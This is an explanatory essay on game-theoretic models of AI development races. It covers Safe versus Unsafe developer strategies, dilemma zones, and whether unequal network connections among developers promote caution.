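# Does diversity among AI developers make a competitive race safer?

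## Which kind of diversity is claimed to help

An AI race is a competition between companies, laboratories or states in which the first to build a certain AI system wins a large prize. The usual worry is that developers in a hurry skip precautions. Most proposed remedies involve regulation or agreements between rivals. Diversity is a less obvious remedy. Some researchers claim that a more varied set of developers is less likely to build AI unsafely during a race.

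The best-known support for the claim that diversity helps comes from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, in which Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated races between developers on several kinds of network. In the last sentence of their discussion, they suggest a policy to "increase heterogeneity or diversity in the network as a way to escape tensions" that a race creates.

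Diversity "in the network" means that developers differ in how many rivals they have. Each developer can be drawn as a dot, with a line to every rival it competes with. In one of the simulated networks, every dot has exactly four lines. In another, called a scale-free network, the average is still four, but most dots have few lines and a handful, called hubs, have very many. The scale-free network is therefore the diverse one. The lines also determine whom a developer can imitate, so a hub has more influence as well as more rivals. The simulated developers are otherwise alike, with the same costs, the same prize to compete for and the same two actions to choose between. The simulations do not include developers' staff, outlook or nationality.

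This kind of diversity could fairly be called "inequality", a word Cimpeanu and colleagues also use. They suggest in their abstract that regulators may profit from the "heterogeneity and inequality among firms and nations". They leave how to make a network more uneven to future research, offering only a couple of examples, such as letting an outside decision-maker change who is linked to whom. They also think the real network of AI firms and researchers is probably very uneven already, which makes it less clear what a policy of increasing the unevenness would add.

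### The claim in public

The press articles closest to the research don't turn "diversity of connections" into "a broader range of contributors and perspectives". Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2021), three of the five people who wrote the network paper, wrote The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, about how regulation should depend on the length of a race. The article doesn't mention networks or diversity, and it seems to describe the group's earlier model, in which every developer competes with every other. The Next Web republished the same text as *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (2022).

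Han's profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded some of this research, accurately describes the network preprint as "showing the impact of network structures" (*The Anh Han*). Teesside University's press notice, *Desire to win the AI race could compromise safety* (2020), reports the research team's warning about racing without tighter regulation but does not mention diversity.

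The researchers themselves use the loosest wording. In *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, a short summary of their work, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues write of "strong diversity among race participants", which they immediately qualify as diversity of connections and peer influence. Later they credit improvements to "diversity in players", without qualification. Someone who read only that phrase would picture players who differ as people or organisations do. In the model, players differ only in their position on the network and in which of the two actions they currently play.

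Other people make the argument about contributors and perspectives, and their versions don't depend on hubs or a race. Finlay and Surman, who lead the Partnership on AI and Mozilla, argue that open-source AI will bring in "new voices and contributions". Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* holds that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, citing experience with earlier technologies.

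The two ideas can conflict. Writers from Mozilla, in Fortune (2023), wanted publicly funded computing to "decentralize and diversify innovation" now concentrated on the platforms of a few large companies. In their sense, diversity increases as those companies matter less, whereas in the network sense it increases when a few developers hold a much larger share of the connections. So anyone who cites the simulations in support of decentralisation has the effect backwards, or at least needs a further argument.

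### Four meanings

"Diversity among AI developers" can mean at least four things, and evidence about one of them says little about the rest.

The simplest kind of diversity is the number of developers. It rose when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and again when Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The Mozilla Foundation argues that more competitors would make AI safer, because competition in other industries has produced cheaper and safer products. The opposite worry is that each new developer is one more rival that might win the race.

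The network simulations study another kind of diversity, in which developers have unequal connections and influence. Google builds general-purpose models, rents out computing and designs its own AI chips, so it competes with different rivals in each market. A start-up that sells only speech software has far fewer rivals. But a developer can be influential without competing in many markets, as a small laboratory that everyone imitates would be. Simulations that use the same links for both competition and imitation can't represent such a laboratory.

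Developers can also differ in capability, goals and judgement. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone run the model), while Anthropic keeps Claude's private. This difference is partly commercial strategy and partly disagreement about which course is more dangerous. Models of this kind of diversity look different from the network models. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), for instance, has just two competitors, who may differ in technical knowledge. It also varies the enmity between them, meaning how bad each thinks it would be if the other succeeded first.

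The last kind is diversity of people and perspectives, either within a developer or among outsiders who work with it. In 2023, OpenAI set up a network of outside specialists to probe its models for dangerous behaviour. Research on staff diversity tends to concern a narrower hazard than a race disaster. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) examines practitioners' views on how a team's make-up affects its ability to find and reduce bias in AI systems. Findings about bias would not by themselves show whether diversity makes a company more willing to delay a launch.

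(A title can mislead here too. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which concerns language models playing a race game, "diverse" refers to variety in how the players behave. That is something a race produces, and none of the four meanings above.)

### When one kind rises and another falls

If the four kinds moved together, the ambiguity wouldn't matter much. They don't.

A merger reduces the number of developers but can increase diversity by the network definition, depending on who competed with whom beforehand. If six laboratories stand in a ring, each competing only with the two beside it, and two on opposite sides merge, the merged laboratory has four rivals while the others still have two each. Connections have become more unequal, so diversity by the network definition has risen. If all six had competed with one another from the start, the merger would have left five laboratories with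 four rivals each, and connections would have stayed equal.

Real mergers also mix people. When Google combined its Brain team with DeepMind in 2023, the merger left one fewer laboratory and brought researchers from two research cultures together in the combined one.

If a government builds a public laboratory and lets universities, nonprofits and small companies use its computers, the number of developers goes up. The variety of goals probably goes up too, since some of the newcomers have no product to sell. If the newcomers challenge the large companies in many markets, connections become more even and network diversity falls. But connections may become less even if the public laboratory itself becomes the rival that everybody watches.

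A dominant cloud supplier, which rents computing to much of the industry, can also raise the number of developers, because small firms can rent machines they could never buy. Those firms then depend on the same hardware, tools and terms of service, which may narrow the differences in how they handle risk. In the simulations, lines connect only rivals, so renting computing to many developers doesn't make a company a hub. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would appear on the map because they also build AI models, but a company that only rented out computing would not, however much power it had over its customers.

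### Races, equilibria and copying

The remaining vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

In this literature, developers are in a race only if the prize for being first is so large that a delay would lose them the win. Many people think AI development fits this description. Conn (2017) listed money, prestige and market power among the rewards for the first team to a breakthrough, and the US government called its 2025 plan "Winning the AI Race", as Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* recounts. Others disagree. One expert in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* objects that AI has no finish line, and Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) questions whether "arms race" is the right metaphor. If the objectors are right about some part of the industry, race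 models don't describe that part, however diverse its developers are.

Safety can slow a developer down for two reasons. First, testing takes time and staff, so a developer that skips some tests finishes sooner. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes the choice between Safe and Unsafe development in roughly these terms. Second, the safer product may be less capable. In *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a competitor can release the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that is safer because the competitor understands it better. Neither effect is inevitable. A system that fails after release may delay its developer more than testing would have.

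An invented example shows what happens when safety does slow developers down. Two developers each decide whether to test thoroughly. If both test, each gets a payoff of 6. If both skip the tests, accidents reduce the gains and each gets 4. If only one skips them, it wins the race and gets 8, while the other gets 1.

If both developers test, either can go from 6 to 8 by skipping, so they won't both keep testing. If both skip, a developer that switches to testing on its own drops from 4 to 1, so neither switches. Both skipping is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet both developers would be better off if both tested. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each player's incentives lead to a result that is worse for all of them.

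Whether developers face a dilemma depends on the payoffs. Suppose disasters become likely enough to halve the expected payoff from skipping tests, so that a lone skipper gets 4 and two skippers get 2 each. Each developer then does best by matching the other, since testing earns 6 rather than 4 if the other tests, and skipping earns 2 rather than 1 if the other skips. Both testing and both skipping are therefore equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which one an industry would end up in.

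Evolutionary game theory offers a way to answer that. Han traces it to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 work on contests between animals. Successful behaviour spreads through offspring in animals, but simulated developers spread it by copying each other, so they don't have to work out what their rivals will do next. The computer repeatedly picks a developer and one of its neighbours at random, and the first copies the second with a probability that rises with how much better the second is doing.

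In the example with halved gains, if the industry is large and everyone meets everyone, testers earn more on average than skippers once they make up over a third of it. Copying tends to spread testing above that threshold and skipping below it. With the original numbers, skippers earn more whatever the mix. The one-third threshold assumes that everyone meets everyone. A tester whose few rivals are mostly testers can do well even when testers are rare overall, so the pattern of connections might matter.

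The "tensions" that Cimpeanu and colleagues hope to escape are an evolutionary form of social dilemma, in which copying spreads one behaviour while the developers as a group would be better off with another. Escaping them might not make the race safer for the public, because the group includes only developers. In the model, a disaster wipes out the gains of those who took the risk, but harm to the public is not counted separately. When the risk is low enough, the developers as a group may also do better by skipping precautions even though copying spreads caution, and escaping the tension would then mean less caution.

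Evaluating the claim starts with defining diversity. The next step is to model a race between identical developers, then add one kind of diversity at a time, so that any change in the outcome has a known cause. The model's assumptions can then be tested on real players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe. Comparison with actual AI companies comes last, because it can only be as reliable as the earlier steps.

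## Set up the race with identical developers

The network simulations build on a simpler model in which all developers are identical. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) gave every developer the same costs, abilities and chance of meeting any rival. Diversity makes a race safer only if diverse developers behave more safely than these identical ones would.

Two developers race to complete W steps of work. In every round, each developer acts either Safe or Unsafe. A Safe developer takes precautions at a cost c and completes one step, so it needs W rounds. An Unsafe developer has no such cost and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, a Safe developer takes 100 rounds and an Unsafe developer takes about 67.

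Developers earn money in two ways. Each round, they share an income of b from intermediate products in proportion to their speed. The developer that finishes first also wins a prize, B, which the two split if they finish together.

Acting Unsafe carries two risks. In each round, customers discover the missing precautions with probability p_fo and refuse the product. The developer then earns nothing that round, and a Safe rival gets the whole market. A developer that never takes precautions also has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it gained from the race. A developer that takes precautions half the time runs half that risk.

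In the simplest version, each developer keeps to one action for the whole race, so there are four possible payoffs. The table gives each payoff as an average per round, with an example in which c = 1, b = 4, B = 10,000, W = 100, s = 1.5 and both probabilities are 0.5.

| Developer and rival | Average payoff per round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe against Unsafe | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c | 1.8 |
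| Unsafe against Safe | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1)] | 75.6 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | (1 − p_r) × [sB/(2W) + (1 − p_fo²) × b/2] | 38.25 |

Two Safe developers split a prize worth 100 per round, and each also earns 1 from its half of the market after paying for precautions. An Unsafe developer racing a Safe one takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 per round. Even with a 50% chance of losing everything, the Unsafe developer can expect about 75. The p_fo² in the last row is the chance that customers catch both developers in the same round, in which case neither earns anything from the market.

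In the example, a developer with a Safe rival earns 75.6 by being Unsafe and 51 by being Safe. With an Unsafe rival, it earns about 38 by being Unsafe and 1.8 by being Safe. Each developer therefore earns more by being Unsafe whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were Safe than if both were Unsafe. Game theorists call this social dilemma a prisoner's dilemma.

### How copying selects a behaviour

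The simulated developers reach this result by copying. If developer A earns f_A and the developer it compares itself with, B, earns f_B, then A adopts B's behaviour with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(β(f_A − f_B))).

The number β sets how much success affects whether A copies B. If β is 0, A copies B half the time, regardless of how well B is doing. As β grows, A becomes almost certain to copy B if B is more successful and almost certain not to if B is less successful.

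Suppose half of a large population is Safe and everyone meets everyone. With the payoffs above, Safe developers average 26.4 and Unsafe ones 56.9. At β = 0.1, the value Han and colleagues mostly use, a Safe developer that compares itself with an Unsafe one copies it about 95% of the time, while an Unsafe developer copies a Safe one about 5% of the time. Safe behavior quickly becomes less common, although it always has some chance of spreading.

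Because copying has this element of chance, the researchers need a way to say which behaviour it favours in the long run. They use risk dominance, where "risk" has nothing to do with disasters. Imagine that every developer is Safe and one switches to Unsafe. The new behaviour may spread to everyone or die out. Now imagine the reverse, a lone Safe developer among Unsafe ones. Whichever behaviour is more likely to take over from a single developer is risk-dominant. In a large population, Safe is risk-dominant if

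(Safe against Safe) + (Safe against Unsafe) > (Unsafe against Safe) + (Unsafe against Unsafe).

This test shows which behaviour earns more when the population is evenly split. In the example, the left side is 52.8 and the right side is 113.85, so Unsafe is risk-dominant. The test also works when a game has two equilibria.

### When the prize is near

In an early race, the prize is worth far more per round than current income, so b and c hardly matter. Dropping them leaves a race that depends only on speed and disaster risk.

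If everyone is Safe, each developer earns B/(2W). If everyone is Unsafe, each earns (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W). Developers as a group therefore do better with safety if 1 > (1 − p_r) × s, which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Copying sets a stricter condition. A Safe developer with an Unsafe rival now earns practically nothing, while an Unsafe developer with a Safe rival earns (1 − p_r) × sB/W. Putting the four payoffs into the test for risk dominance gives B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), or

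p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between the two thresholds is the dilemma zone, in which the developers would all be better off Safe but copying makes them Unsafe. At s = 1.5, it runs from a disaster probability of 0.33 to one of 0.78. Below 0.33, Unsafe development pays better for the group and copying favours it too. Above 0.78, both favour safety. (Keeping b and c in the calculation moves the upper threshold only slightly, to 0.77.)

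This zone is wide enough that Unsafe development can be the norm even when it carries a three-in-four chance of losing everything. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, an earlier version of the same work, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) calculated how often a population of 100 developers would be in each state. At p_r = 0.75, everyone was Unsafe 81% of the time, even with a small β of 0.01. At p_r = 0.9, Unsafe development almost disappeared.

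The researchers conclude that regulation should promote safety inside the dilemma zone and would have no effect above it. They argue that below the zone, compulsory precautions would reduce welfare, meaning the developers' average payoff. For example, with p_r = 0.1, each developer earns about 69 per round if everyone develops unsafely, compared with 51 if everyone develops safely.

The dilemma zone also contains two different games. At s = 1.5, a developer with a Safe rival does better by being Unsafe only if p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67. Up to that point, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. From there to 0.78 they face a problem of trust, because each does best to be Safe if the other is. At p_r = 0.7, for example, a developer with a Safe rival would earn 51 by staying Safe and about 45 by switching. Both being Safe is then an equilibrium, but so is both being Unsafe,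 and copying favours the Unsafe equilibrium unless roughly 79% of developers are already Safe. A regulator could therefore solve the trust problem by getting most developers to start Safe, but this would fail in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When the prize is distant

In a late race, the prize is so many rounds away that current income matters more. If B is still 10,000 and there are a million rounds to go, the prize is worth 0.01 per round, compared with 4 for the market. Speed no longer brings a large payoff, and the chance that customers discover Unsafe development becomes much more important.

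Without the prize, each developer in an all-Safe population earns b/2 − c. In an all-Unsafe population, each earns (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²) × b/2. The group does better with safety if

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / [b(1 − p_fo²)].

With b = 4, c = 1 and a 0.6 chance of discovery per round, the threshold is about 0.22. If the disaster probability is 0.1, below that threshold, and s stays at 1.5, two Unsafe developers earn 1.16 each and two Safe ones earn 1.0 each, so the group would do better to skip the precautions. But a Safe developer earns 2.0 against an Unsafe rival, while an Unsafe developer earns only 0.88 against a Safe one. Safe is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma in reverse, in which competition leads to more caution than the developers would choose together.

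Discovery explains the reversal. When customers reject an Unsafe product, the Safe rival gets the whole market for that round, so each developer pays for safety partly to win the other's customers. Winning them only moves money between developers, while the cost of precautions is a loss to the group.

The reversal therefore needs some monitoring. If customers never discover Unsafe development, Safe is risk-dominant only when

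p_r > [4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)] / [b(1 + 3s)],

which is 0.64 with the same costs and speed. The group would prefer safety from 0.5 upwards. Between 0.5 and 0.64 the unmonitored late race has the familiar problem of too little caution. With these numbers, the direction of the conflict changes once the chance of discovery passes about 0.175.

(Anyone checking these results against the preprint by Cimpeanu and colleagues will run into three misprints. Its table of payoffs lacks the square on p_fo for two Unsafe developers, both late-race inequality signs point the wrong way, and the formula for risk dominance holds only when p_fo is zero.)

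Han and colleagues conclude from the late race that weaker monitoring can raise welfare where competition makes developers too cautious. This awkward policy lesson follows from their payoffs, but "too cautious" here means only more cautious than is best for the developers' income.

Developers' beliefs about which race they are in also matter. Han and colleagues warned in an earlier version of their paper that announcing the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a broad range of intellectual work, might speed up the race and reduce precautions. The 2020 version, *To Regulate or Not*, adds that belief in a race can bring one about. In the model's terms, a company that persuades its rivals that the prize is near moves them from the late race to the early one, even if the technology hasn't changed.

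### Developers that respond to their rivals

Real developers could make their precautions depend on what others do, and the baseline includes such a strategy. A conditionally safe developer is Safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous choice. Two conditionally safe developers stay Safe throughout, but one with an Unsafe rival becomes Unsafe from the second round on.

This kind of reciprocity achieves almost nothing in an early race, though it often sustains cooperation in other repeated games, where a player that exploits its partner loses the benefits of working together later. The conditional developer loses one round before it reacts, and from then on both move at the same speed, so the Unsafe rival stays ahead and takes the whole prize. With the earlier example's numbers, the conditional developer earns about 1.5 per round, slightly less than the 1.8 of a developer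 that stayed Safe, because customers can now reject its products as well. Reciprocity also leaves the boundaries of the dilemma zone unchanged.

This depends on the assumption that a developer one round behind after a hundred rounds gets none of the prize. If a close second place were worth something, or if developers could see a rival's plans before it acted on them, threatening to match an Unsafe rival would be a better deterrent.

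In a late race, losing a single round out of a million makes no noticeable difference. The conditional developer soon earns the same market income as its Unsafe rival, while two conditional developers benefit from mutual safety. Han and colleagues found that conditional safety does better than unconditional safety when monitoring is weak. When monitoring is strong, unconditional safety does better, because a developer that retaliates by dropping its own precautions is likely to lose its customers too.

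Under the published payoffs, a conditional strategy starts to beat Unsafe at exactly half the disaster probability at which universal safety becomes beneficial. Without monitoring and with the usual costs, these thresholds are 0.25 and 0.5. Conditional developers would therefore shift the unmonitored late race from too little caution to too much.

That result depends on an apparent omission. Under the model's stated rule, disaster risk rises with the share of Unsafe rounds. A conditional developer facing an Unsafe rival is Unsafe in all rounds but one, so it should run almost the full risk, yet its payoff in the matrix contains no disaster term. Adding the missing factor of 1 − p_r doubles the lower threshold, which makes the two thresholds equal. Conditional developers would then beat Unsafe ones exactly when universal safety gives a higher payoff. This correction strengthens the case for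 reciprocity in a long race and removes the case that reciprocity causes excessive caution.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

So far, an Unsafe developer loses only its gains in a disaster. It can't end up worse off than if it had never entered the race, and its rival loses nothing. Many people who worry about advanced AI fear a disaster that would also ruin the competitors and everyone else.

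The choice matters to a dispute about the race between states. Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled their paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In Root's model, mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

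Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, disputes the premise. She grants that the developers say they are racing and behave accordingly. But a prisoner's dilemma requires that going fast be in each developer's selfish interest, and she argues that this isn't clear.

A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose two rivals can either build a dangerous system or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If one builds, it wins something worth V, unless the system causes a disaster that costs everyone D. Call the probability of that disaster q. Building while the rival pauses is worth (1 − q)V − qD, which is negative if

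q > V / (V + D).

The threshold is 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, neither rival wants to build as long as the other pauses, so both pausing is an equilibrium and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

Mutual building is also an equilibrium, because if the rival is going to build anyway, pausing doesn't remove the danger, while building offers a chance of winning. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will help. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

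In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating on a partner that complies, so an agreement needs penalties. Inspections alone would only reveal the cheating. In a stag hunt, a side has no reason to cheat if it is sure its partner will comply. The hard part is providing that assurance, and inspections could be enough to do so.

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be for the other side to win, though people often use that to justify racing. How bad losing would be matters only to a developer whose rival builds, and the threshold concerns a developer whose rival has paused. Fear of losing can make trust harder to establish, but it can't by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

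The values of q, V and D are debatable and may differ between decision-makers. A leader who hopes that AI will cure ageing within their own lifetime might value winning about as much as they fear disaster, which raises the threshold to 50%. Another who thinks disaster very unlikely could be in a prisoner's dilemma even with a much larger D. Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on beliefs about disaster, and calling it one takes particular beliefs for granted.

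### A disaster that harms both developers

The same change can be made to the Safe and Unsafe payoffs. In the mildest version, a disaster wipes out the Safe rival's gains as well as the Unsafe developer's. In the early example, this cuts the payoff of Safe against Unsafe from 1.8 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, so it penalises the Safe developer without adding to the Unsafe developer's losses. Han and colleagues report that sharing losses this way leaves the early race unchanged and makes Unsafe behaviour more common in the late race.

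A disaster that does additional damage has more effect. Suppose it costs each of the two developers a further D, spread over the rounds like the other payoffs, and that two Unsafe developers cause it with the same probability as one, 0.5. The four payoffs become:

| Developer and rival | With additional damage D | If D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 51 | 51 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 1.8 − D/2 | −48.2 |
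| Unsafe against Safe | 75.6 − D/2 | 25.6 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 38.25 − D/2 | −11.75 |

Once D exceeds about 49, slightly less than what a developer earns when everyone is Safe, a developer with a Safe rival prefers to stay Safe, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But copying still favours Unsafe until D reaches about 122. Between these values, mutual safety is stable once established but difficult to reach from a mixed start. In the column for D = 100, for example, about 59% of developers must be Safe before safety spreads.

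Even this assumes that the damage stays within the pair. If a disaster hurt every developer in the population equally, it would lower f_A and f_B by the same amount. The imitation rule depends only on the difference between them, so unsafe behaviour would spread just as fast, however large D was. A developer that thinks ahead can treat its own losses from a shared disaster as a reason for caution, but one that only copies whoever is doing best can't, because the developer it copies has suffered just as much.

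## Give developers unequal connections

In the baseline race, every developer competes with every other, so all have the same number of rivals. Cimpeanu and colleagues (preprint 2020, Scientific Reports 2022) kept the game and its payoffs and changed only who competes with whom.

They compared four networks of competing developers. In a complete graph, 100 developers all compete with one another, as in the baseline. In a square lattice, 1,024 developers sit on a 32-by-32 grid whose edges wrap round, so each races its four nearest neighbours. The other two are scale-free networks of 1,000 developers. Developers in these networks also have four rivals on average, so comparing them with the lattice isolates the effect of unequal connections.

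A Barabási–Albert network grows by one developer at a time. Each newcomer links to two existing developers and is more likely to choose those that already have more links, so early leads tend to grow. By the standard formula for such networks, about half of the developers end up linked to only two rivals, while three or four in a thousand are linked to 40 or more.

In a Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin network, the newcomer instead picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends. Developers with more links still attract more newcomers, because a randomly chosen link is more likely to be one of theirs. But each newcomer now forms a triangle with its two rivals, which already compete with each other. Network researchers call a network with many triangles "clustered".

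Every developer starts as Safe or Unsafe at random, races each of its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Developers then compare totals and copy each other by the baseline rule. Cimpeanu and colleagues set β to 1, ten times the value that Han and colleagues mostly used. Because totals can differ by hundreds, a developer almost always copies a richer neighbour it looks at and almost never copies a poorer one. For the scale-free maps, the researchers built ten networks of each type and ran the race 25 times on each network, for 10,000 generations a run.

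Each link in these networks is a separate race with its own prize. A scale-free network of 1,000 developers has about 2,000 links, and so about 2,000 prizes. A hub linked to 40 rivals can win 40 of them.

### Safer early races, riskier late ones

The lattice gave almost the same results as the complete graph, except that a little Safe development survived near the top of the early dilemma zone, where the complete graph had none. Giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four made no real difference. Limiting whom a developer meets doesn't help much if every developer still has the same number of rivals.

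Scale-free networks had a much larger effect. In the early race, they reduced Unsafe development across most of the dilemma zone (disaster probabilities of 0.33 to 0.78 at s = 1.5). Clustered scale-free networks reduced it most, and clearly more than Barabási–Albert networks at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.65.

Near the bottom of the zone, unequal connections did not help, and Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators would still have to constrain developers there. They call this the low-risk case, although even at the bottom of the zone an Unsafe developer has a one-in-three chance of losing everything.

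In the late race, by contrast, scale-free networks weakened the excess caution that strong monitoring produces when disasters are unlikely, so Unsafe development became more common. Cimpeanu and colleagues count this as a success, writing that "Diversity enables beneficial innovation". But they also found that some Unsafe development persisted at disaster probabilities where the developers themselves would have earned more by being Safe, though they say this was rare.

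Even if their assumptions hold, the simulations support the claim that diversity makes a race safer only for races with a near prize and a fairly high risk of disaster. In the simulations, unequal connections push developers towards whatever benefits them most as a group, which is caution in the early dilemma zone and risk-taking in a low-risk late race. Someone who cares mainly about harm to the public should welcome only the push towards caution.

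### How a Safe hub beats an Unsafe one

The baseline payoffs show where the effect comes from. In the early example, a Safe developer earns 51 from a Safe rival and 1.8 from an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe developer earns 75.6 from a Safe rival and 38.25 from an Unsafe one. Suppose a hub has 40 rivals, half of them Safe. The table gives the hub's total payoff per round with this mix and after all 40 rivals have copied it. The late-race rows use the earlier example with a 0.6 chance of discovery and a disaster probability of 0.1.

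| Hub with 40 rivals | Half of its rivals are Safe | All its rivals have copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Early race, Safe hub | 1,056 | 2,040 |
| Early race, Unsafe hub | 2,277 | 1,530 |
| Late race, Safe hub | 61 | 40 |
| Late race, Unsafe hub | 41 | 46 |

In the early race, the Unsafe hub starts with more than twice the Safe hub's income, but both earn far more than the small developers around them. A developer with two rivals can earn at most 151, by being Unsafe while both rivals are Safe. The small developers therefore copy their hub, whether it is Safe or Unsafe.

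Once neighbours start to copy their hubs, the Safe hub gains Safe rivals and its income almost doubles. The Unsafe hub earned its income by outrunning Safe rivals, so it loses about a third of that income as they turn Unsafe. If the two hubs are linked and compare incomes at this stage, the Unsafe hub copies the Safe one, and its neighbours then turn Safe too.

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, observed this in a general cooperation game, where "cooperators" correspond to Safe developers and "defectors" to Unsafe ones. Players with few connections first adopted the strategies of nearby hubs, and the hubs competed with each other later. In one run, the last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 steps, and cooperation then rose quickly as its followers switched too.

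Once all its rivals imitate it, a hub earns from each of them what every developer would earn from each rival if the whole industry behaved as the hub does. So when a Safe hub and an Unsafe hub of equal size are both fully imitated, the winner is the one whose behavior would be more profitable if the whole industry adopted it. This is why the same networks encourage caution in one race and discourage it in another. In the late race, the Safe hub earns more at first because it takes customers from Unsafe rivals, but it loses that income as its rivals become Safe, and the Unsafe hub overtakes it.

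If imitation were always complete and all hubs were the same size, the early dilemma would disappear. A Safe hub would beat an Unsafe one whenever the disaster probability exceeded 1 − 1/s, which is the bottom of the dilemma zone. In the simulations, though, the Unsafe hub's neighbours also compare themselves with other developers, and some stay Safe or switch back. The Unsafe hub earns more for each Safe neighbour, because it can outrun them. A Safe hub earns 2,040 when all 40 of its rivals have copied it. The next table shows how many of an Unsafe hub's 40 rivals must be Safe for it to earn more than that.

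| Disaster probability | Unsafe hub's income if all its rivals are Unsafe | Safe rivals it needs to get ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1,989 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1,836 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1,530 | 14 |
| 0.65 | 1,071 | 38 |

At a disaster probability of 0.65, an Unsafe hub gets ahead only if nearly all its rivals are Safe, and that can't last because the rivals copy it. At 0.35, the hub needs only two Safe rivals to get ahead. This is probably why the networks fail near the bottom of the zone.

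Hubs also differ in size, and a larger Unsafe hub can earn more than a smaller Safe one. That may explain the overshoot in the late race. At a disaster probability of 0.3, where the group does better with safety, a hub imitated by all 40 of its rivals earns about 40 if it is Safe and about 36 if it is Unsafe. An Unsafe hub imitated by 45 rivals would earn slightly more than the Safe hub with 40, although its behaviour is worse for everybody.

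### The idea began with public goods

Francisco Santos, who co-wrote the AI study, had made a similar argument in 2008 with Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco. Their paper in Nature, *Social diversity promotes the emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, isn't about AI or races. In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay into a common pool. The pool grows by some factor, and all members share it equally, including those who paid nothing. The group does best if everyone pays, but each member is tempted to let the others do it.

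In the 2008 model, people are placed on a network whose links determine which groups they belong to, so better-connected people belong to more groups. *Seeking the roots of collective cooperation* (2008), the university press release about the paper, explains that diversity in the number and size of these groups, and in how much each person contributes to them, promoted cooperation. The benefit was largest "whenever the act of giving is more important than the amount given", meaning that each contributor gives one fixed total however many groups they belong to.

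The difference is easier to see in two-player games. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, studied a two-person prisoner's dilemma in which each contribution is multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2, then split equally between the players. If a player contributes 1 and the factor is 1.5, each player gets 0.75, so a lone contributor loses 0.25, while two contributors gain 0.5 each. Under one rule, a hub with 40 partners contributes 1 to each game, or 40 in all. Under the other, it contributes 1 in total, split equally among the 40 games.

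Defectors dominated on networks where everyone had the same number of partners. Scale-free networks sustained cooperation under both the per-game cost and the fixed total cost, and much more of it under the fixed total. Pacheco and colleagues describe this as a change in the game that the population as a whole plays. Under the per-game cost, the scale-free population behaved as if it were in a stag hunt, with cooperation spreading once enough people cooperated. Under the fixed total cost, cooperation had the advantage from almost any starting share, even below 1%.

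The AI race uses the per-game cost, so a Safe hub with 40 rivals pays for precautions 40 times, as if it had to repeat its safety work for every competitor. This hardly matters in the early race, where paying only once would save the hub 39 out of an income of about 2,000. It matters much more in the late race, where paying once would raise a Safe hub's income among Safe rivals from 40 to 79, well above the Unsafe hub's 46 in the table. Whether a large developer can reuse the same precautions across many products could therefore determine whether hubs tend to be Safe or Unsafe in a long race.

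### Divide the hub's income by its number of rivals

Hubs in these simulations earn more because they play more games. To test how much this matters, Cimpeanu and colleagues reran the scale-free races and divided each developer's total payoff by its number of neighbours. The connections were just as unequal, but most of the effect disappeared, leaving results close to those for the complete graph and the lattice. The early dilemma zone showed slight improvements, and in one part of the late race the scale-free networks produced more undesirable Unsafe development than the networks with equal connections.

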